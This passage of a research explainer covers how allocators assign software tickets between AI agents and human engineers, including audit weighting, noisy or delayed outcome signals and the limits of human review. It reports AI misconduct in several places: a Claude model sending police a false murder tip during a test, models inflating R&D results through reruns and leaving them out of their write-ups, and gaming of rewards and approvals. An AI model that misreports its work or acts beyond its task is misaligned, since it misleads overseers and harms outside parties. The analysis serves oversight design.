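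The lottery can give some tickets a higher chance of being audited than others. Suppose the company audits one in eight of the 200 difficult tickets and one in 32 of the 800 plain ones, which is 25 of each. It finds ten failures among the difficult tickets and one among the plain ones. The raw failure rate of 11 in 50, or 22%, is far too high because difficult tickets are overrepresented in the audits. Inverse-probability weighting, which Gao and colleagues applied to past human decisions, corrects this too. Each failure found counts as eight if the ticket is difficult and 32 if it is plain, which gives $10 \times 8 + 32 = 112$ failures, or 11.2%. With the same 50 audits, the margin of error falls from about 8 percentage points to about 6.

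Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, combine this weighting with predictions. For failures, their estimate is

$$\hat f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m(x_i) + \frac{R_i}{p_i}\bigl(Y_i - \hat m(x_i)\bigr)\right],$$

where $\hat m(x_i)$ is the predicted chance that ticket $i$ failed, $p_i$ is its chance of an audit, $R_i$ is 1 if the audit took place and 0 otherwise, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the ticket failed. The first term uses the prediction for every ticket, and the second corrects it with the audited ones. A ticket with a one-in-eight chance counts eight times when it comes up and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the predictions are bad, provided that the prediction for a ticket doesn't use that ticket's own audit. Good predictions make it more precise.

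Ameur and colleagues also work out which tickets are most useful to audit. The chance of an audit should be proportional to $\sqrt{\hat m(1-\hat m)}$, which is largest when a failure is as likely as not, but every ticket should have some minimum chance. Without that minimum, failures in a group that the model wrongly rates as safe would again go unseen.

A company that has a second language model judge every task, and corrects for that judge's average error rate, can still misjudge its agents because the judge's errors can depend on the kind of work. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three automatic judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest task records, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In their partly synthetic test with four agents, applying the same correction to all of them gave errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents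 correctly in 250 attempts. With random human audits, the average error for every agent was below 0.3 points.

Correcting the judge separately for each kind of task can leave some groups with too few human labels. With 48 groups and 600 human-labelled examples, only 21% of tasks fell into a group with enough labels, and the estimates were off by 19 points on average. With 4,800 examples, they were still off by 8. Auditing a random 12% of tasks reduced the error to about 2 points, but this is the error in an agent's overall success rate. An allocator that needs a separate rate for each of 12 groups has to divide its audits among them, so 50 audits would give each group about four.

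The allocator can also use audit results directly in its reward estimates, with the same weights. A failure that had a one-in-20 chance of being audited then counts as 20 failures, so a single audit can change which mode the allocator chooses. Updating the estimates in batches and widening their margins of uncertainty accordingly is probably better.

Ordinary confidence intervals can also mislead managers who check results as they arrive. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a single check, at a time fixed in advance. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated such intervals after every task, for up to 3,000 tasks, all the intervals in a run contained the true rate in only 53.5% of simulations. A confidence sequence, a wider interval designed for constant checking, contained it throughout the run in 99.5%. This guarantee holds only while the agent and the mix of tasks stay the same.

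Random audits are also likely to miss rare disasters. If one autonomous ticket in 1,000 exposes customers' payment details, 50 audits have a 95% chance of missing every such ticket, and an audit that does find one comes after the change has gone live. The company still needs a rule, set in advance, that keeps tickets with this risk out of autonomous mode.

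## What happens when outcome signals are noisy, late or reward the wrong thing?

Even when every ticket produces a result, the result can be wrong. A test can fail because a server was down, and a customer can praise a fix that breaks a week later. Suppose such errors flip a share $e$ of the labels at random, turning successes into failures and failures into successes. A mode with a true success rate of $p$ then has a recorded rate of

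$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p,$$

so the recorded gap between two modes is the true gap times $1-2e$. If $e$ is 0.2, true success rates of 0.90 for autonomous mode and 0.80 for human-only mode turn into recorded rates of 0.74 and 0.68. The gap has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.06.

If a fifth of the labels are flipped, the measured gap between modes shrinks to 0.6 of its true size. The number of tasks it takes to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the allocator needs about $1/0.6^2 = 2.8$ times as many when success rates are near a half. At higher success rates, the flips also make the labels more variable, which raises the number further. With success rates of 0.90 and 0.80, the gap reaches twice its standard error after about 100 tickets per mode if the labels are right, and after about 456 if a fifth of them are wrong.

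Resler and Mansour (2018), in *Adversarial Online Learning with noise*, prove that a similar penalty applies to bandits even when the results follow no stable pattern. With $K$ arms and $T$ tasks, the best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}/(1-2e)$, up to logarithmic factors. At $e = 0.2$, this rate is two-thirds higher than with correct labels. The learner doesn't need to know $e$, because flipping every arm's labels at the same rate doesn't change how the arms rank.

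The ranking of modes can change when the labels for one are noisier than those for another. Suppose a colleague checks each engineer's work and mislabels 5% of it, while an unreliable automatic test mislabels 25% of the agent's. The engineers' true success rate of 0.80 then appears as 0.77, and the agent's true rate of 0.90 appears as 0.70, so the agent looks worse even though it is better. Resler and Mansour show that if flip rates vary between arms and rounds and the learner can't see them, regret can grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

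A company that knows the flip rates can correct for them. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (2017) studies learners that know, for each arm, how the average of the recorded results depends on the average of the true ones. The agent's corrected average is $(0.70 - 0.25)/0.50 = 0.90$. To estimate the flip rates, engineers could carefully relabel a random sample of tickets from each mode. But the correction is sensitive to errors in the flip rates. If the company estimated the agent's flip rate at 15% instead of 25%, it would get a corrected average of 0.79 and still rank the agent below the engineers.

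### How bad luck starves a good option

Noisy labels also make it more likely that the better mode will do badly in an early trial and be dropped. Suppose autonomous mode has a true success rate of 0.90 and human-only mode has 0.80. Human-only mode already has a long record, and the allocator gives autonomous mode six trial tickets before settling on whichever mode has the higher average. Autonomous mode then needs at least five recorded successes to win. It falls short 11% of the time if the labels are correct, and 49% of the time if a fifth of them are wrong. When it falls short, the allocator, like any greedy rule, never tries it again, even though it is the better mode.

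Exploration prevents this. If autonomous mode has succeeded on four of six tickets and human-only mode has a firmly established success rate of 0.68, Thompson sampling would still choose autonomous mode for the next ticket about 40% of the time, because six results leave its true success rate so uncertain. A simpler safeguard is to send each permitted mode a small, fixed share of tickets at random. If that share is 5% and autonomous mode's true success rate is 0.10 lower, the extra trials cause five more failures per 1,000 tickets.

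That is a low price unless a single failure is very expensive.

### Failures too rare to learn from

Suppose letting an agent work autonomously saves €1 a task but causes a loss of €5,000 once in 1,000 tasks. The average result is a loss of €4 a task. After 500 tasks, there is a 61% chance ($0.999^{500}$) that no loss has occurred, in which case the allocator has recorded a gain of €1 on every task. If one loss has occurred, the recorded average is a loss of €9 a task, more than twice the true figure.

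A clean record does put some limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of $n$ clean tasks in a row is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $f$ gives roughly

$$f \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which is the highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence. The next table applies it to the example. The last column subtracts €5,000 times this highest rate from the €1 saving.

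| Clean tasks so far | Chance of this record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Highest compatible rate | Pessimistic result per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 0.6% | −€29 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% | −€14 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% | −€4 |
| 15,000 | 0.00003% | 0.02% | €0 |

The rule assumes that somebody notices every failure, that the tasks are alike and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. If an agent completes a thousand tickets about button labels without a failure, that is no evidence of how reliably it would change payment code.

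An allocator that scores tasks only as successes or failures treats the €5,000 loss like any other failure. Severity weights correct this by subtracting each failure's cost from the reward. The average reward is then right in the long run, but learning is much slower. UCB1 requires rewards between 0 and 1, and on a scale that fits a €5,000 loss, the €1 saving shrinks to 0.0002 and autonomous mode's true average loss of €4 per task shrinks to 0.0008. UCB1's bonus doesn't fall below 0.0008 until a mode has been tried tens of millions of times. Weights also don't help before the first loss, because there is no loss to weight yet.

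Pessimistic promotion deals with that gap by moving a type of task to autonomous mode only when the saving exceeds the severity times the highest failure rate compatible with the record. Here, promotion would take more than 15,000 clean tasks, which most software teams won't see in years. The required number also depends heavily on the estimated severity. If somebody had put it at €500, the allocator would have promoted the task type after just over 1,500 clean tasks, and a bad agent has a 22% chance of completing that many without a recorded failure.

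The rule holds back good agents too. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would gain the company €0.50 a task in autonomous mode, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 tasks without a failure. Even if it does, the company has given up about €7,500 by then. Supervised tickets can supply the evidence at less risk. But when losses are this rare and this large, waiting for the allocator to learn won't work. A hard rule against autonomous mode should stay in place until tests designed to provoke the failure give a better reason to lift it.

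### What theory guarantees about delay

Some results arrive long after the allocator has assigned the next hundred tickets, but in theory delay alone is fairly harmless. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that if each arm's results come from a stable distribution, delay only adds a term to the regret, proportional to the largest number of results outstanding at any one time. For 5,000 tickets with random delays that average 50 tickets, the paper's formula gives no more than about 110 outstanding results on average. The added regret stays close to that of a slow start, however many tickets follow.

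Late results do more harm if the results can shift arbitrarily. Joulani and colleagues handle this by running several copies of a learner. Each new task goes to a copy that isn't waiting for a result, or to a new copy if all of them are waiting. With up to 99 results outstanding, there may be 100 copies, each learning from about a hundredth of the tasks. If the original learner's regret grows with the square root of the number of tasks, the combined regret is up to ten times as large as it would be without delays.

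Contextual bandits also tolerate delay. *Delay-Adaptive Learning in Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Xu and Zhou, 2020) adapts both UCB and Thompson sampling to late rewards. The UCB version widens its confidence margin according to how many rewards are missing, while the Thompson sampling version adds each reward when it arrives. In both, regret still grows with the square root of the number of tasks, multiplied by a factor that rises with the average delay and with how often very long delays occur. Long delays are common in practice. The paper cites a study of the advertising company Criteo in which more than 10% of customer responses were at least two weeks old.

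Their basic model assumes that a result's delay has nothing to do with the task, the chosen option or the result itself. This is doubtful for software changes. A change that crashes the product produces a complaint within minutes, but one that stores passwords badly may cause none until somebody breaks in a year later.

### Why a slow harm looks like a success

The theory above also assumes that the learner can tell a missing result from a good one. When the only signal is a complaint, silence might mean that the change works or that the complaint hasn't come yet.

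Counting tickets as successes when no failure has surfaced yet favours whichever mode has grown most recently, because more of its tickets are new. Suppose every failure takes exactly eight weeks to surface. The company has put 1,000 tickets through each mode, but 800 of the autonomous tickets and only 200 of the human-only ones are less than eight weeks old, so any failures among them are still counted as successes.

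| Mode | True failure rate | Tickets over eight weeks old | Failures recorded | Recorded failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 10% | 200 | 20 | 2% |
| Human-only | 5% | 800 | 40 | 4% |

The agent appears to fail half as often, although it actually fails twice as often. The low figure leads the allocator to send it more tickets, which lower the figure further because their failures haven't surfaced yet. This happens even though the delay is the same in both modes and every failure eventually surfaces. Comparing only tickets old enough to have settled fixes the problem, but the allocator then learns from each ticket eight weeks late.

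Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, study the same ambiguity in online shops, where only a purchase sends a signal. Their method waits for a fixed window. If no purchase arrives by then, it treats the outcome as no purchase and ignores any later signal. It also widens its confidence margin to allow for recent choices whose windows are still open.

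If a share $\tau$ of the signals arrive within the window, the method in effect estimates $\tau$ times each option's true value. This scales all the options by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. However, the main term of the regret bound grows in proportion to $1/\tau$, so it doubles if only half the signals arrive in time. Vernade and colleagues suspect that this overstates the effect of missing signals, since the corresponding lower bound grows only with $\sqrt{1/\tau}$. A window twice as long as the average delay catches at least half of the signals.

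A shop that ignores late purchases loses a little precision, but ignoring late harms is more serious because the slowest harms include some of the worst. The shrinkage is also no longer equal if the agent's mistakes take longer to surface than the engineers' do. The agent then gets the same unearned advantage as a worker whose failures nobody reports.

In one real case, detection took 72 days. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, although it had none. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was carrying out a test in which it made up and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic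 discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

No allocator was involved in this case, but one with a 30-day window would have permanently recorded the task as a clean run. A later safeguard can hide a harm while limiting it. Here, the website had marked the tip as spam, which kept it from detectives but also left the people most likely to complain unaware of it.

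Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this kind of form submission with three other types of unintended action and describes the real-world impact as minimal. Anthropic still turned off internet access for all internal testing of Claude until it could confirm that its safeguards work. An allocator needs a similar way to act on serious harms instead of averaging them into a success rate. It should keep the record of who did each task long after the learning window closes. If a severe report arrives late, the allocator should immediately suspend the mode for that type of task, however good the mode's average is.

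### When the reward measures the wrong thing

Random errors average out as results accumulate, but an error that consistently favours one mode does not. An allocator that maximises the measured reward will shift tasks towards the mode that the error favours most. If two modes do equally good work, the error alone determines which one the allocator chooses.

Speed is an obvious example, as the low ratings of Alibaba's quick AI-only chats showed.

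Counting closed tickets misleads in a subtler way, because it includes fixes that don't work. Suppose an agent closes 95 of 100 tickets, but 20 of its fixes fail. Engineers close 85 of 100, and four of their fixes fail. The engineers have solved 81 problems and the agent 75, but the agent scores higher, 95 to 85. The 20 customers whose fixes failed then open new tickets, and the agent closes 95% of those as well, so a failed fix never lowers its closure rate. The company can correct the measure by counting a returning problem against whoever first handled it, provided it can recognise the new ticket as the old problem.

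A language model acting as judge could grade every ticket cheaply. An even-handed judge, even a rather poor one, behaves like random noise and leaves the order intact. But suppose the judge approves 90% of all good work, 60% of the agent's bad work and 20% of the engineers' bad work, perhaps because the agent's mistakes come with fluent explanations. If 80% of the agent's changes and 88% of the engineers' are good, the approval rates are

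$$0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.6 \times 0.20 = 0.84 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.2 \times 0.12 = 0.82.$$

The agent comes out ahead, and the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

More faithful measures are available, but they take more human time. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on the regular work of their research group, Epoch AI, including graphic design and research planning. They held the models to the standards they apply to people, which they say is more work than running most standard benchmarks. The two best models averaged 65%. They say benchmark scores overstate real usefulness partly because benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. An allocator's reward has the same flaw if it comes only from what is easy to grade, because it leaves out how well the other tasks were done.

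An agent's own report is the easiest outcome signal to collect and the least trustworthy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a better way of training AI. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time. The benchmark was the improvement from a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. In their write-ups, both models presented the work as a success.

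The models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good one. If a method has no effect and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs averages about three points above the true level. According to the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Claude Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's omitted them. Owen and Bye call this likely reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what it is supposed to measure, but they leave open how far the models intended to mislead.

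Much of the write-ups was accurate, but they described the new mechanisms in detail without mentioning that these had little effect or came from existing work. Checking each sentence might not have exposed these omissions, so the researchers had to check the results themselves. An allocator that used such reports as its outcome signal would have credited both models with a success and assigned them more research.

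A company should therefore get the outcome signal from a source other than the worker, whether the worker is an AI or a person. The agent's report can still help decide where to look. Easily collected measures such as speed and a judge's approval can help predict quality, as long as random human audits correct the prediction separately for each mode. If approval rises but audited quality doesn't, the allocator is learning to increase approval without improving the work.

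### Corrupted results and strategic workers

The errors so far are unplanned, but someone may also change results on purpose, for example by filing false complaints about a rival's work. Robust bandit theory measures such interference by its total size $C$, roughly the sum of the changes to the rewards. Its guarantees typically add a term that grows with $C$ to the ordinary regret, so a few false results do limited damage, but the damage can keep growing without limit if they keep coming.

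Without this protection, a single false result can lead a learner to the wrong choice. In the six-ticket trial, five successes would have been enough to qualify autonomous mode, but one false complaint would reduce the count to four and disqualify it.

The simplest defence against false labels is a wider margin of error. If at most $C$ of a mode's $n$ success labels are false, its average is off by at most $C/n$, and the allocator can add that amount to its bonus. With one false label, it adds 0.17 after six tickets and 0.01 after 100, so it keeps trying a mode until one false label has little effect on the mode's average. The extra trials reduce reward, and the company has to guess $C$.

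No method can withstand unlimited interference. A proof in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a case in which an adversary shifts every reward by slightly less than half the gap between two options. The better option stays better, but the difference becomes too small to detect in the time available. If two options differ by 0.10 per task, for example, shifting each reward by about 0.046 reduces the gap to 0.008. Over 1,000 tasks, these shifts add up to about 46, though each one is too small to notice.

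Another common defence, discarding extreme results because they may be false, is dangerous for an allocator. In the earlier example, the one extreme result in 1,000 is the genuine €5,000 loss, and a learner that discards it will rate autonomous mode as safe. A person should investigate extreme results instead.

In a strategic bandit, an arm can choose how well to perform or what to report, depending on how it expects the allocator to react. Suppose a supplier earns a fee for each ticket its agent handles. It runs an expensive version of the agent for the first 100 tickets, which succeeds on 95 of them, and then switches to a cheap version that succeeds on 60%. If the alternative agent succeeds on 80% and the allocator compares overall averages, the supplier keeps the work for about 75 tickets after the switch. If it had run the expensive version for 1,000 tickets at the same success rate,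 it would keep the work for about 750. The usual regret bounds don't cover this case because they assume that an arm's results don't depend on the allocator's rule.

People can also act strategically. Engineers who dislike a type of ticket could work on it slowly until the allocator stops sending it to them, and reviewers who fear for their jobs could reject good work by the agent. An AI agent can show the same pattern without planning to. If its developer keeps whichever version is assigned the most work, versions that score well on the allocator's measure will survive, whether or not they do the job better.

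Payment terms can offer some protection against a supplier gaming the reward, for instance by making part of the fee depend on audits months later. Audits should also be random and unannounced, and continue after a worker has earned a good record. Keeping the reward formula secret may slow gaming, but people can infer the formula from which work is rewarded, and training can adapt a model to it in the same way. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest workers to question the allocator, which seems a poor trade in a system that decides who does what.

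## Does human review of AI work catch the errors?

An allocator can send a ticket to supervised mode, but it can't make the engineer read the change carefully. HAAS counts a task as supervised even when the person does only a tenth of it. Many organisations depend on human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

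### Why a supervisor might not step in

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models a supervisor and an AI. Only the AI knows how good its proposed action is, and only the supervisor knows how much she values each possible result. The AI can go ahead without asking, and then the supervisor can't intervene. If it asks first, she can trust it or oversee it, which here means she can stop the action.

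In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. A safe grab is worth 430 to the supervisor, and a hazardous one costs her 840 on average. The robot's sensors have found a damaged shelf bracket, so it knows that this grab is hazardous. The supervisor can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 0.30. She therefore expects

$$0.70 \times 430 - 0.30 \times 840 = 49.$$

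Stopping the robot is worth 0, so she would trust it even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot makes the hazardous grab without asking.

If they both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the request would be a warning and she would stop the grab. She would then lose 100 to a hazard instead of 840, and her average result per proposal would rise from 49 to $0.70 \times 430 - 0.30 \times 100 = 271$. The robot doesn't know her values, and some supervisors might accept the risk, but Tong shows that asking is still worthwhile if the chance that she would want to stop exceeds $100/840$, or about 12%.

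A warning is still useful despite some false alarms, but not many if hazards are rare. With these values, the supervisor should stop the robot only if the chance of a hazard is above $430/1270$, or 34%. When 30% of proposals are hazardous, a request from the robot raises the chance above 34% unless the robot also asks about more than 84% of the safe proposals. When 1% are hazardous, the supervisor does better to trust the robot despite a request if it asks about even 2% of the safe ones.

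In ordinary supervised mode, the agent submits every change for approval, so a request doesn't indicate whether the change is dangerous. An engineer who knows only that most changes are fine has the same reason to approve as the warehouse supervisor. It would help if the agent marked the few changes it has reason to doubt.

Tong describes two ways repeated rounds can fix the failure. The supervisor can learn from accidents, because 90% of hazardous grabs topple the stack or drop the item and safe grabs never do. Or the robot can ask even though it expects her to trust it this time. The first hazardous grab still goes ahead, but she now knows about the hazard and stops the robot in later rounds. Both work only if the hazard stays the same from round to round. That condition fits a robot with one persistent fault better than a coding agent that makes a different mistake on each ticket.

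Both also rely on the robot and the supervisor sharing a reward. Even a supervisor who has learned to expect accidents can stop the robot only when it asks. A robot rewarded for the number of items it moves would have no reason to ask, so the supervisor could no longer infer from its silence that the shelf was safe.

### Can people spot the errors?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

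The effect of combining people and AI depended largely on which performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team, in which the AI had the same accuracy on both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
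|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These experiments suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, review becomes less useful as agents become better at the task than their reviewers. However, the experiments used old AI. Review may also be well worth having even if it lowers average accuracy, for example when a reviewer spoils a few good changes but stops one that would leak customer data.

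Later experiments measured more directly how people respond to wrong answers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, tutors who saw only the AI's label accepted wrong labels 66% of the time, and crowd workers did so 75.5% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier test in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong, so the figures don't apply directly to hospitals.

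How much work it takes to disagree also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Many software teams similarly make rejecting a change more work than approving it, because approval takes one click and rejection requires an explanation.

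Human review can avoid the losses found in the meta-analysis, even where the AI is stronger than the reviewer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people checking court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes. They also did better than the assistant on most of the legal requirements they checked, although people without it did worse than the AI on all of them. In a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists usually identified the model's invented findings, and the combination made fewer errors overall.

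### Approval as a habit

Users of AI agents often face dozens of small requests in a session, unlike a cardiologist reviewing one patient's file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users miss errors.

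Anthropic had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught only six that the check missed, so combining the two would have raised the total to 943.

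Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with its own automated check, and the testers' own projects were not at risk. Engineers protecting their own code might well be more careful, but the 13.6% catch rate would have to rise a lot before review could count as a dependable safeguard.

Some errors also don't show in the approval prompt. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe an agent told to send an auditor summary totals only. It copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the report contains. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, with one of four kinds of prompt.

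| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance, since the adjusted difference of 7.9 points has a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Real reviewers would probably do worse than the people in any of these rows, because half of their requests aren't harmful and they see far more than 12.

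A better display can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Other users don't check at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

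### What the allocator learns from an approval

If the allocator uses a reviewer's approval as its outcome signal, it records every careless approval as a success for the AI. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are bad, and reviewers approve all the good ones but catch bad ones only as often as Anthropic's testers did. The recorded failure rate is 1.7% early in a session and 0.5% after 50 prompts. The agent's failure rate appears to have fallen by more than two-thirds, but only the reviewers' attention has changed. If the allocator responds by sending reviewers more of the agent's work, they will probably catch an even smaller share of the bad changes.

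The error matters most when a company decides whether to move a type of task to autonomous mode. The $3/n$ limit on the failure rate after $n$ clean tasks assumes that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers catch only a share $c$ of the bad changes, the highest rate compatible with $n$ approvals in a row is

$$f \approx \frac{3}{nc}.$$

The table applies this to 100 approvals in a row.

| Share of bad changes caught | Where the share comes from | Highest compatible failure rate |
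|---|---|---|
| 100% | Perfect reviewer | 3% |
| 76% | Best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study | 4% |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers overall | 22% |
| 5% | The same testers after 50 prompts | 60% |

In the last row, an agent that fails on 10% of its changes has a 61% chance of getting all 100 approved. An allocator that treated every approval as correct would put the agent's failure rate at 3% or less and could promote the agent.

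*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. People who approve less can still be supervising. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run without approving each step but interrupt it more often. Interrupting takes effort, so it is probably a more informative signal of the outcome than a click on "approve".

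Rewarding approval also undermines the shared goal in Tong's model. An agent that warns about its doubtful changes will have more of them rejected, so the allocator will give it less work than an agent that says nothing. To avoid this, a company could ignore rejections that followed an accurate warning, or count them in the agent's favour.

When approved work later turns out to be defective, its record should be changed from approved to failed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether each defect in AI work was found during review, after review or in production. If reviewers found six defects and another four were found later, the reviewers caught at most 60%. The true share is lower if some defects were never found, so random audits are still necessary.

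### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A company can measure the catch rate $c$ by planting known errors among the changes people review. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate this rate to within about ten percentage points. It would also need a reliable way to withdraw any planted error that a reviewer approved. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, point to two precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review flagged agent activity at AI companies.

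Planted errors can also counteract people's tendency to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, a bias that grows as the agent improves and its errors become rarer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, report that students who knew that 10% of a set of images showed cancerous cells missed 51% of those images. They then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. A third of the images people saw were tests with immediate feedback. When 20% of the test images also showed cancerous cells, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the ordinary images. Raising the share in the test images to half reduced the misses but increased the false alarms.

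If a company's agent gets 2% of changes wrong, planting nine faulty changes for every 100 real ones would raise the share of bad changes that reviewers see to about 10% and add 9% to their work. Nobody has shown that the effect carries over from cell images to software, where each check takes longer and errors vary more. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that such tests probably overstate real detection, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. The measured rate is therefore best treated as an upper limit in the formula above.

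### Second reviews

A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. Suppose both use the best prompt from Hossain and colleagues' study and either can block a request. If their errors were independent, together they would approve 6% of harmful requests instead of 24%, but block 26% of harmless ones instead of 14%. The real benefit will be smaller, because the same convincing explanation can mislead both reviewers.

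A majority vote can miss more errors than a single reviewer. If each reviewer misses 51.1% of the errors, as the students in Epping and colleagues' study did, a majority of three independent reviewers misses 51.6%, and larger groups miss more. When a change could cause serious harm, one reviewer's objection should be enough to hold it.

Reviewers should form their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent human and AI judgements instead of showing people the AI's advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends that people judge first, and that they give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI. For example, an engineer reviewing an AI's change could write down what it should affect before opening it, then check whether it affects anything else.

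An automated check can serve as another reviewer and doesn't get tired. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. People can't easily catch what the monitors miss if they see only what the monitors flag. At Anthropic, the monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them.

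### Limiting the load

The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests that reviewers should see fewer requests, but that alone is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through 18 simulated actions, seven of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond the task.

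| Arrangement | Average prompts per person | Share of overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model approves some actions, person decides the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

People in the third group chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan recruited some of that group later, so assignment to it was not fully random, and 18 actions may be too few for fatigue to matter. Still, these people did not make better decisions despite having fewer to make.

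Limiting reviewers' load is useful if it lets them check the right changes more thoroughly. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study, a reviewer can check about 221 requests an hour quickly with the short description, or 108 carefully with the best prompt. If 10% of the 221 are harmful, quick review of them all catches about ten, and careful review of a random 108 catches about eight. Careful review does better only if the allocator can select a half that contains at least 60% of the harmful requests, or if the unreviewed half is held instead of going ahead.

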